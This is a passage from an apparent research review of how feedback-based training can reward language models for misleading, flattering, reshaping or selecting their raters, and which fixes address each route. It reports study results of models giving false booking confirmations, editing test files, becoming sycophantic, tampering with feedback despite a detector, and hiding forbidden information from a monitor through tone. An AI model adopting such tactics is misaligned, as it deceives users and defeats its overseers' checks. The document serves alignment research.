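- *Automated grading.* A program or model scores the work. The learner can influence only the text, files and tests within its reach.
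- *Selection among finished models.* Developers try each candidate on a group of users and release the one that does best. A model gets credit for everything it did to its group during the test.

The table marks each incentive as absent, present, revealed or pursued, based on the furthest stage that the evidence or argument supports. Entries marked "revealed" are based on argument.

| Method | Belief route | Preference route | State route | Collection route |
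|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of labels, frozen reward model | Pursued, with flawed graders: more convincing wrong answers | Absent once the rated answer ends | Revealed: compliments that raters liked | Absent, unless the learner wrote the answers that raters compared |
| Repeated rounds of fresh labels | Pursued: the robot hand that seemed to grasp | Present: tastes can shift between rounds | Revealed: compliments that raters still like | Present: raters can leave between rounds |
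| Live user ratings or retention | Pursued in simulation: false booking confirmations | Present, and revealed if later visits count | Revealed: praise just before a rating | Pursued: Cursor's agent put off edits |
| Multi-turn training | Pursued in simulation: carrying on as if a booking had not failed | Revealed: the conspiracy recommender | Pursued in simulation: advice that led to a risky but enjoyable act | Revealed: ending a conversation before a bad rating |
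| Automated grading | Pursued: a forbidden source of answers that the grader could not detect | Absent with a frozen judge, beyond a single evaluation | Absent if the judge scores each answer separately | Pursued: edited test files |
| Selection among finished models | Revealed: GPT-4o's praise may have convinced test users | Pursued in simulation: readers' interests shifted | Revealed: GPT-4o's praise may have cheered test users up | Pursued in simulation: the audience narrowed |

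The simulations by Williams and colleagues appear in two rows because their models were trained on thumbs-up feedback for whole conversations, some two turns long. The last row draws on population-based training, which selects among learners during training instead of afterwards. No entry in the preference column shows a learner changing what real people want.

### What developers report using

Companies combine these methods. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta collected new comparisons from trained annotators while developing successive versions of its social chatbots. Within each version, reinforcement learning optimized only the last reply in a fixed conversation. The team then tested the new version for a week, typically on 10% of traffic, and compared those users' activity with that of an equal group using the current version. In a separate Meta project, Han and colleagues used predicted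 heart reactions directly as a reward.

OpenAI, Cursor and the developers of the mental-health chatbot Ash have also trained on signals from live users, and OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group before launch. Automated grading is common for programming and mathematics. These accounts contain the least evidence for training over whole conversations, and Nie and colleagues list developing better methods for it as a remaining challenge.

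### Why freezing the reward model is not enough

The learner cannot influence a frozen reward model, but the model still rewards whatever misled or flattered the raters it was trained on. Suppose it scores an answer at q + m, where q is the answer's quality and m is the average amount that answers of that kind added to the raters' scores by misleading or flattering them. A sound answer with q = 2 and m = 0 scores 2. A worse but more impressive answer with q = 1 and m = 1.5 scores 2.5, so training favours it even though no rater sees it. If the raters later see through such answers, m falls to zero in their new ratings, but the frozen model's score stays at 2.5.

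The size of m depends on the labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly answers validated the user in three public collections of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more validating than the other in 28.4% of cases and less validating in 19.8%, a margin of 8.6 points. The margin was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

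Some of this preference is justified, because agreeing with a user who is right is good service. Cases where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim are more informative. In those cases, raters favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but leaned slightly toward the less validating answer in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter.

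A weak preference in the labels can still have a large effect after training. In the Chatbot Arena figures, the odds favour the more validating answer by 28.4 to 19.8, or 1.43. If a reward model's scores reflected those odds, the ideal solution of the RLHF objective would double the odds of the more validating answer with β at 0.5, and multiply them by about 37 with β at 0.1. This is an upper estimate, since a real reward model would attribute part of the margin to quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons.

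The researchers trained models against an automated judge, which can be biased by its instructions rather than by raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

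For each value, the team trained one copy of a small Llama model with criteria that emphasized the value and another with criteria that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group wrongly went along with the user in 39.9% of test answers and the second in 36.9%, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 at step 10. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions, so automated judges don't favour agreement in general. But where the criteria did reward agreement, the learner became more sycophantic without changing the judge.

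Frozen scores also contain ordinary prediction errors. The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons when scored by a reward model trained on user conversations, but in only 43.7% when scored by one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, average activity among people who used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the learner exploited scores that did not generalize beyond the reward model's training data.

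Fresh labels can correct such errors. A reward model trained on Meta's labels up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of annotators' choices in its latest batch of finished conversations, but 57.2% in the next batch, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the new batch to its training raised the second figure to 72.1%. Fresh labels don't help when raters still can't see the problem, as with the robot hand. They also come from people who may have spent months seeing the learner's earlier answers, so any changes in those people can affect the reward.

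### When changing what people want earns reward

A learner can gain reward by changing what someone wants only if that person judges something after the change, and training credits the judgment to the behaviour that caused the change. A chatbot trained on a single round of labels may change its users' tastes after release, but their later opinions never reach the reward model.

However, the delay between changing a preference and being judged on it can be very short. If an assistant talks a customer out of a trip and the customer then rates the answer, the new preference already affects the rating. A reward model trained on such ratings can learn to favour such answers before it is frozen. The risk is smaller when paid raters judge other people's conversations, because the answers aren't about the raters' own plans.

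Short-sighted training can also spread a change in wants without rewarding the learner for causing it. Take the conspiracy recommender again, but suppose that it can't tell users apart and learns in each round only from their immediate reactions. Everyone who saw conspiracies in the last round is now influenced, and everyone else is in their natural state. If 40% of users saw them, the average rewards are:

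- show conspiracies: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−100) = −20
- do nothing: 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 10 = −34

Training therefore favours showing conspiracies to everyone. By the next round, all users are influenced, and each exposure gives a reward of 100. This happens only if more than 110/310 of users, or about 35%, already saw conspiracies. Below that share, the same training removes the conspiracies, and all users return to their natural state.

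The recommender is never rewarded for turning anyone into a conspiracy theorist, because it learns only from what people already want. The counterexample therefore doesn't refute the claim about reward, but it does refute the stronger claim that one-step training leaves people's wants unchanged. If a developer started with a feed full of conspiracy theories, the audience could still end up wanting nothing else.

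A method that trains on one reply at a time can still reward effects that come later. Meta's model predicted whether a user would continue a conversation within the next ten minutes. If it had been used as a reward, it would have credited a single reply for what the user did in that time. A reward that predicted activity in a user's second week would cover up to two weeks. Han and colleagues warn that such distant outcomes are much harder to predict, so the incentive might be present but hard for training to find.

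Longer training episodes do not guarantee more influence. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. No one has shown this yet, so the preference entry for multi-turn training rests on theory.

### When a different pool of raters earns reward

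A learner can gain reward by driving raters away only if later ratings count toward its reward and training favours the behaviour that drove them away, for instance by comparing the learner with others that kept their raters. Later ratings don't count if the reward model is frozen. Even when ratings are collected repeatedly and do count, training may not favour that behaviour.

Even then, departures can push training further in one direction. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer short replies and 40 prefer detailed ones. A reward model fitted to their choices scores short replies ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher. Training then shortens the replies, and half of the users who wanted detail leave. The next round of labels comes from the 60 users who prefer short replies and the 20 remaining who prefer detailed ones, so the score gap grows to ln(60/20) = 1.10. With β at 0.5, training on the new scores multiplies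 the odds of a short reply by 9, up from 2.25 in the first round. The learner was not rewarded for the departures, because each round scored only replies, but the departures still widened the score gap that had led to them.

Selection among models can meet both conditions, as population-based training did in the simulated news site. The length of the test limits which effects selection can reward. A week-long comparison can credit a model for annoying people into leaving within that week, but not for departures or changes of taste that take a month. Running one test after another doesn't remove this limit if each candidate's score comes only from its own week.

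Developers could also select models without exposing users to them. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted chance of a heart reaction correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. Han and colleagues suggest using such predictions, together with other checks, to block releases that would make users less satisfied. Users can't leave during such a test, so it can't reward a candidate for driving them away. But it would favour the tastes of users who gave hearts in the past.

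The collection route doesn't always need repeated collection or selection, because it also includes influencing when people rate and what they see. A learner with live users can affect both within one conversation, as Cursor's agent did. Han and colleagues' heart-trained chatbots tended to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Alignment tampering needed only one round of labels.

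### How memory lets a learner match the tactic to the person

A model usually has no information about the individual paid annotator who rates it. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then use only tactics that work on annotators on average. This protection weakens when annotators hold the conversation themselves, because their messages reveal something about them. Meta had some annotators judge finished conversations and had others chat with a character and rate its replies turn by turn.

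When users rate their own conversations, the learner can gain reward by targeting individuals, but only if it identifies the right ones accurately enough. Suppose again that encouraging a harmful habit raises ratings by 2 points among the 2% of users who are gameable and lowers them by 2 points among everyone else. A learner that recognizes 90% of the gameable users raises its average rating by 0.02 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.036 points. If it also mistakes a share f of the other users for gameable ones, it loses 0.98 × f × 2 points. Targeting therefore raises the average rating only if f is below about 1.8%. The learner can rarely identify people that reliably from one message, but it might be able to from months of stored conversations.

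Existing models do respond to information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions written to invite sycophancy, each tailored to an invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a different user's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was only 2.4 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the question.

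Results from real conversation histories are less uniform. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then used those histories to generate new answers to questions about personal conflicts. Memory profiles increased the rate of overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. In a separate task, explanations of political topics reflected the student's own views more closely only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. This supports the idea that memory increases sycophancy by giving the model information about what to match.

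But matching is only part of the effect. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a long personal conversation somewhat raised inappropriate agreement even when the conversation came from a different user. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days, with or without personalization. Several changes in how people interacted with the chatbot came mainly from repeated exposure, not personalization. A learner without memory may therefore still affect people who use it every day.

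These studies show an ability that training could exploit, but none of them rewarded a model for using what it knew about a person. Such a reward could keep people influenced, as the conspiracy recommender shows. If the recommender can recognize which users already like conspiracies because of its influence, one-step training teaches it to leave other users alone but keep showing conspiracies to these users, which prevents them from returning to their natural wants. This can happen however few users are influenced, because the recommender no longer has to choose one policy for everyone.

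A frozen reward model can also cause reward lock-in if it represents a single user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user approved of unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

A developer could test whether training teaches a chatbot to exploit its memory of users. The developer would train the chatbot on live ratings with access to users' profiles, then randomly give some users replies based on another person's profile. If those users approved less, the chatbot had been relying on what it knew about each person. Approval would also fall if the personalization were honest, so independent reviewers would have to judge whether the correct profiles had made the advice more useful or only more agreeable.

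## Which fixes address which route

Most fixes restore only one link between behaviour and reward. For example, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops belief models that may correct for what a rater failed to see, but they don't help if the learner has changed what the rater wants. Some fixes for one route even increase the reward available through another.

### Helping evaluators see what happened

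The most direct fix for the belief route is to reward the outcome instead of someone's impression of it. If a travel company checks the airline's system for the ticket, a false confirmation earns no reward. Developers can run similar checks on programs and mathematics problems, although a learner that can read or edit the tests may get around them. They usually can't check advice or long summaries this way, so they have tried to help raters find mistakes.

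*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on faults in programs. To create known errors for testing, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. The critic caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors working without it, who took about 50 minutes per program. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its comments reported fewer of these than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries.

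How much an AI helps human raters depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When the AI also showed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. The raters improved with practice, after which even the evidence alone stopped helping.

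In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and with a weighted vote among several judges it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are clear gains, but guessing would give 50%. Accuracy didn't improve with a single adviser instead of a debate, but that comparison favours debate because the adviser had to defend the false statement half the time.

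Those debaters had not been trained to win. A critic that is trained to win becomes another learner that can gain by misleading the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to argue that given solutions were wrong. A weaker, frozen model acted as the judge and voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

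Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell. With one, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because long texts swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but kept the critic from explaining some points properly. The judge was a model throughout, so we don't know whether human raters would stay reliable under the same pressure.

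*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a judge. Debate reduced the judge's rate of approving wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Like the fact-checking study, this suggests giving evaluators something they can check, since a second opinion they can't check may only replace one unverified claim with another.

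### Rating after the consequences

An evaluator who knows the outcome is harder to mislead about it. Waiting for real consequences is slow and can expose people to harm, so *RLHS* simulates them. A shopper talks to an assistant and decides whether to buy something. A model then simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding that the new television lacks the resolution they needed. The evaluator rates the conversation only after this simulation. If the simulator doesn't receive the assistant's claims, the assistant can't earn reward by making the product sound better than it is.

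The researchers trained one assistant on a language model's immediate ratings and another on ratings the model gave after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people used the assistants in shopping scenarios and rated them twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and at most 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

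| Assistant trained on | Rating at once (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at the end of the conversation, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

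Hindsight helps raters catch only the problems that the later information reveals. In the human study, people who didn't buy a product learned nothing new before their second rating, so an assistant that talked them out of a suitable one would probably have kept its score. The simulator also needs access to the facts. If it were given only the log in the CUDA example, it could repeat the rater's mistake.

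Real delays also reduce the number of people who respond. Suppose the travel company asks for ratings a week later, when the 20 deceived customers have discovered that they have no ticket. If all 100 customers answer, approval is 60%. If all 60 successful customers answer but only 15 of the other 40 do, approval is 60 out of 75, or 80%. This is the same wrong figure the company would get without the delay, even though the deceived customers now know the truth.

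Feedback given in hindsight can also reward a system for changing what people want. If the assistant talks a customer out of a trip, the customer may still be glad a week later. Carroll and colleagues warn that scoring everything by what a person wants at the end gives a system "carte blanche" to influence those wants.

### Using earlier wants, and limiting credit for later effects

The opposite approach is to judge the learner by what the person wanted before the learner could influence them. The travel company could save each customer's first request and ask a reviewer whether the assistant fulfilled it. This would catch the 20 cases in which customers changed their minds under pressure. It would not catch concealment, because a reviewer who reads a false confirmation will conclude that the assistant fulfilled the request.

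A fixed standard also penalizes good advice, such as a warning about the August heat, and can lock in wants that the person would have outgrown. Judging by the wants people would have developed without the system allows for natural change, but somebody has to estimate those wants, for instance from a group that didn't use the system. The support for these standards is theoretical.

Developers can instead keep the learner from getting credit for changes that pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in situation s to maximize

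reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

MONA maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The learner can still follow a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer, but it gets no credit for a later gain that the overseer didn't foresee.

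The conspiracy recommender no longer counts the points for later videos in favour of the first, so it leaves Bob alone unless the overseer approves of influencing him. If Bob already likes conspiracies, the next video still scores 200 points more than doing nothing. The overseer's approval would have to outweigh that difference for Bob to return to his natural wants.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on programming tasks and in simulated worlds. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. MONA scored the tests separately, without credit for the later code, and the model's programs did better on independent tests. This also addresses a form of the collection route, because the tests determine what the grader checks.

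In another problem, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor that penalized mentions of nationality didn't detect the hints. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality. But the hints came back when the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model reached from the summary.

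Farquhar and colleagues therefore caution against hindsight feedback, because a rating based on outcomes can reward a plan that no overseer would have approved. Their disagreement with *RLHS* is partly about which failure matters more. Hindsight helps when a single piece of advice misleads someone about its consequences, whereas MONA is meant to prevent multi-step strategies. MONA doesn't prevent a sycophantic reply that earns its reward immediately, and the learner can still gain by misleading the overseer about the future.

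Agents trained with MONA also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. None of their tests involved changing what a person wants, so the argument for using MONA against the preference route is based on the mathematics of credit assignment.

### Separating a rating from the rater's state

In the earlier example, answer A won 40% of comparisons with rested raters, 70% with tired ones and 55% with an equal mix. Shuffling the order of the work prevents one model's answers from all arriving at the end of the day and lets developers compare early and late ratings of similar material, but it doesn't change the 55%. Limiting session length addresses the tiredness itself. If it reduced the share of tired raters to a fifth, A would win 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%, and the ranking would be right again.

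In their first experiment, Jain and colleagues let people work for an hour or two and used only each person's first 28 ratings. They did this to even out differences in speed, so the experiment shows that such limits are practical but not that they reduce fatigue. With these limits, developers need more raters or get fewer labels.

Asking the same person again after a rest tests for fatigue more directly, if a comparison group shows how much ratings change anyway. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using timestamps, rater identities and records of distressing material to look for changes in preferences within sessions. If preferences still drift after accounting for the topic, the model version and the rating instructions, the rater's state becomes a more likely explanation. Finding no drift would weaken their hypothesis. They have not yet done this audit.

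Developers can also correct for features that tired raters tend to favour. To control for length, they can add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B)))).

They fit γ along with the scores and then train the learner on r alone. The same method can be applied to features of style, such as lists or compliments. It removes the average effect of length whether that effect came from fatigue or from sound judgment, so it can also discard a justified preference for concise answers. As with the remedies for alignment tampering, somebody has to name the unwanted feature first.

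*Decoupled approval* has the learner draw two actions independently from its current policy, carry out one, and ask for feedback on the other (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*). Suppose a compliment cheers up a user and adds 0.5 to whatever they rate next. Normally, the reply with the compliment gets the extra 0.5. With decoupled approval, the user receives one reply and rates another, so the rated reply is just as likely to get the 0.5 whether or not it contains a compliment.

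If action a changes the feedback by c(a), the feedback on a separately drawn action k is

true approval of k + c(a).

Since a and k are independent, the average of c(a) is the same for every k and doesn't affect which k training favours. This holds only if the influence adds the same amount to the rating of every action. If the rated reply itself contains a compliment that cheers the user up as they read it, training still rewards the compliment.

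The team tested this in a simulated world where learners collected apples and movable blocks stored their feedback, so pushing a block could change the score. They counted the share of episodes in which a learner disturbed its feedback:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning / policy gradient) | 26% / 18% |
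| Decoupled approval (Q-learning / policy gradient) | 12% / 6% |
| Feedback stored out of reach | 6% |

Most of the improvement comes from judging actions one at a time, and the rest comes from decoupling. A program supplied the approval, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people could rate actions the learner never took.

Decoupling doesn't reliably protect a person's wants, because a change in wants affects some ratings more than others. Suppose the recommender takes one action and then asks Bob to rate another, drawn separately. His ratings favour conspiracies once the recommender shows them more than about 35% of the time, as with the one-step training described earlier, even though he never rates the action that influenced him.

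### Reaching the raters and answers that are missing

Fixing the collection route requires controlling who gives ratings and what they compare. The voice-assistant study by Xiu and colleagues took one request per person, which keeps frequent users from dominating the result, and used reviewers, so the score doesn't depend on who chooses to click. But a sample of current users misses people who have already left. To include them, a company has to draw its sample before they leave.

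A *fixed panel* follows the same people whether or not they keep using the product. Panel members may need payment to keep answering. They also see more of the learner over time, so their wants and standards may change. In a later part of their study, Jain and colleagues used separate groups of raters for each version of the helper, which keeps raters from carrying experience from one version to another. A company could use a fixed panel to track departures and new raters to judge answers.

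When some people don't answer, developers can give more weight to respondents who resemble them. *Inverse-probability weighting* counts each respondent 1/q times, where q is their chance of answering. If 15 of the 40 failed customers answered, q is 0.375 and each of the 15 counts 2.67 times. Together they represent all 40, and approval falls from 80% to 60%. But this requires knowing which customers failed. A company that knows only that 75 of 100 people answered gives every respondent a weight of 1.33, and approval stays at 80%.

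A very small q also causes problems, because a person with a q of 2% counts 50 times. Xiu and colleagues also tried *overlap weights* when they compared users after helpful and unhelpful responses. These avoid such extremes by giving the most weight to people who could plausibly have been in either group, so the result describes those people rather than all users.

Developers can control what raters compare by taking some answers from people, other models or edited versions of the learner's own answers. In the experiment by McAleese and colleagues, for example, contractors chose which bugs to insert, so the model's habits didn't limit which errors the evaluation covered. But the inserted bugs tended to be more severe and harder for people to find than natural ones, so using both kinds is safer. Decoupled approval doesn't supply this variety, because both of its actions come from the learner.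 Context swapping doesn't either, because it changes which learner benefits from a shift in the audience, not which answers the audience compares.

### Finding out why approval rose from 60% to 80%

The booking example began with 60 successful trips and 60% approval. The next table shows what each check would find after approval rose to 80%. It assumes that each check changes only one thing and that ratings would otherwise stay the same.

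| Cause of the rise | Trips booked | Approval once raters know the facts | Approval by the original request | Approval after the mood passes | Approval if all 100 customers answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Belief | 60 | **60%** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Preference | 60 | 80% | **60%** | 80% | 80% |
| State | 60 | 80% | 80% | **60%** | 80% |
| Collection | 60 | 80% | 80% | 80% | **60%** |

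Counting trips shows that something other than better work raised approval, but not what. To identify the cause, the company should correct false beliefs before it tests for changed wants, and it should wait only briefly when it tests for mood. After a week, the deceived customers would also lower their ratings, and the company could mistake a false belief for a passing mood.

Causes can also overlap, as in the earlier case where 10 unhappy customers left, the assistant flattered 12 others, and 72 of 90 raters (80%) approved. Getting ratings from the missing 10 lowers approval to 72%. Waiting for the flattery to wear off, on its own, lowers it to 60 of 90, or 67%. Doing both brings it back to 60%.

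A company shouldn't put all of these checks into the reward. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an earlier learner, then penalized a new learner whenever the detector found tampering. The new learner still tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped detection in 46%. Judge filters failed similarly in the therapy simulations, where the learner became harmful by training on conversations that had passed the filters. The travel company could reward confirmed tickets and use follow-up interviews with a random sample of customers only for audits. If it used those interviews to choose between many versions of the assistant, a version could succeed by influencing them too.

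### The fixes compared

Evidence that a fix improves ratings is weaker than evidence that it removes a learner's incentive to influence its evaluator, so the last column shows which kind of test exists for each fix.

| Fix | Route | Main cost or gap | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the outcome | Belief | Many tasks have no clear check, and learners can exploit weak ones | Strong where the check is sound |
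| Critiques for raters | Belief | Invented faults and over-reliance | Good for finding errors; little on training against human raters |
| Debate | Belief | The critic can mislead the judge too | Moderate: gains with human judges, and one training study with an AI judge |
| Rating after the outcome | Belief | Can reward changed wants; real delays lose raters | Moderate: a 200-person test of models trained on simulated ratings |
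| Earlier or uninfluenced wants | Preference | Can lock in bad wants; doesn't expose concealment | Theory only |
| MONA | Preference and collection, over several steps | Loses good plans that the overseer can't foresee; leaves immediate flattery | Moderate in simulations; none changed a person's wants |
| Shuffling, session limits and repeated ratings | State | More raters and more time | Weak: no direct test in RLHF |
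| Control for length and style | State | Can remove justified preferences | Weak as a remedy for fatigue or mood |
| Decoupled approval | State | Fails if the influence favours some answers over others | Good in a simulated world; untested with people |
| Random samples and fixed panels | Collection | Cost; panel members change with exposure | Sound in principle; untested against a learner that drives raters away |
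| Weighting for missing ratings | Collection | Requires knowing who stays silent | Moderate: better estimates with simulated raters |
| Comparison answers from outside the learner | Collection | Somebody has to write or choose them | Weak: a sound argument, but no direct test against alignment tampering |
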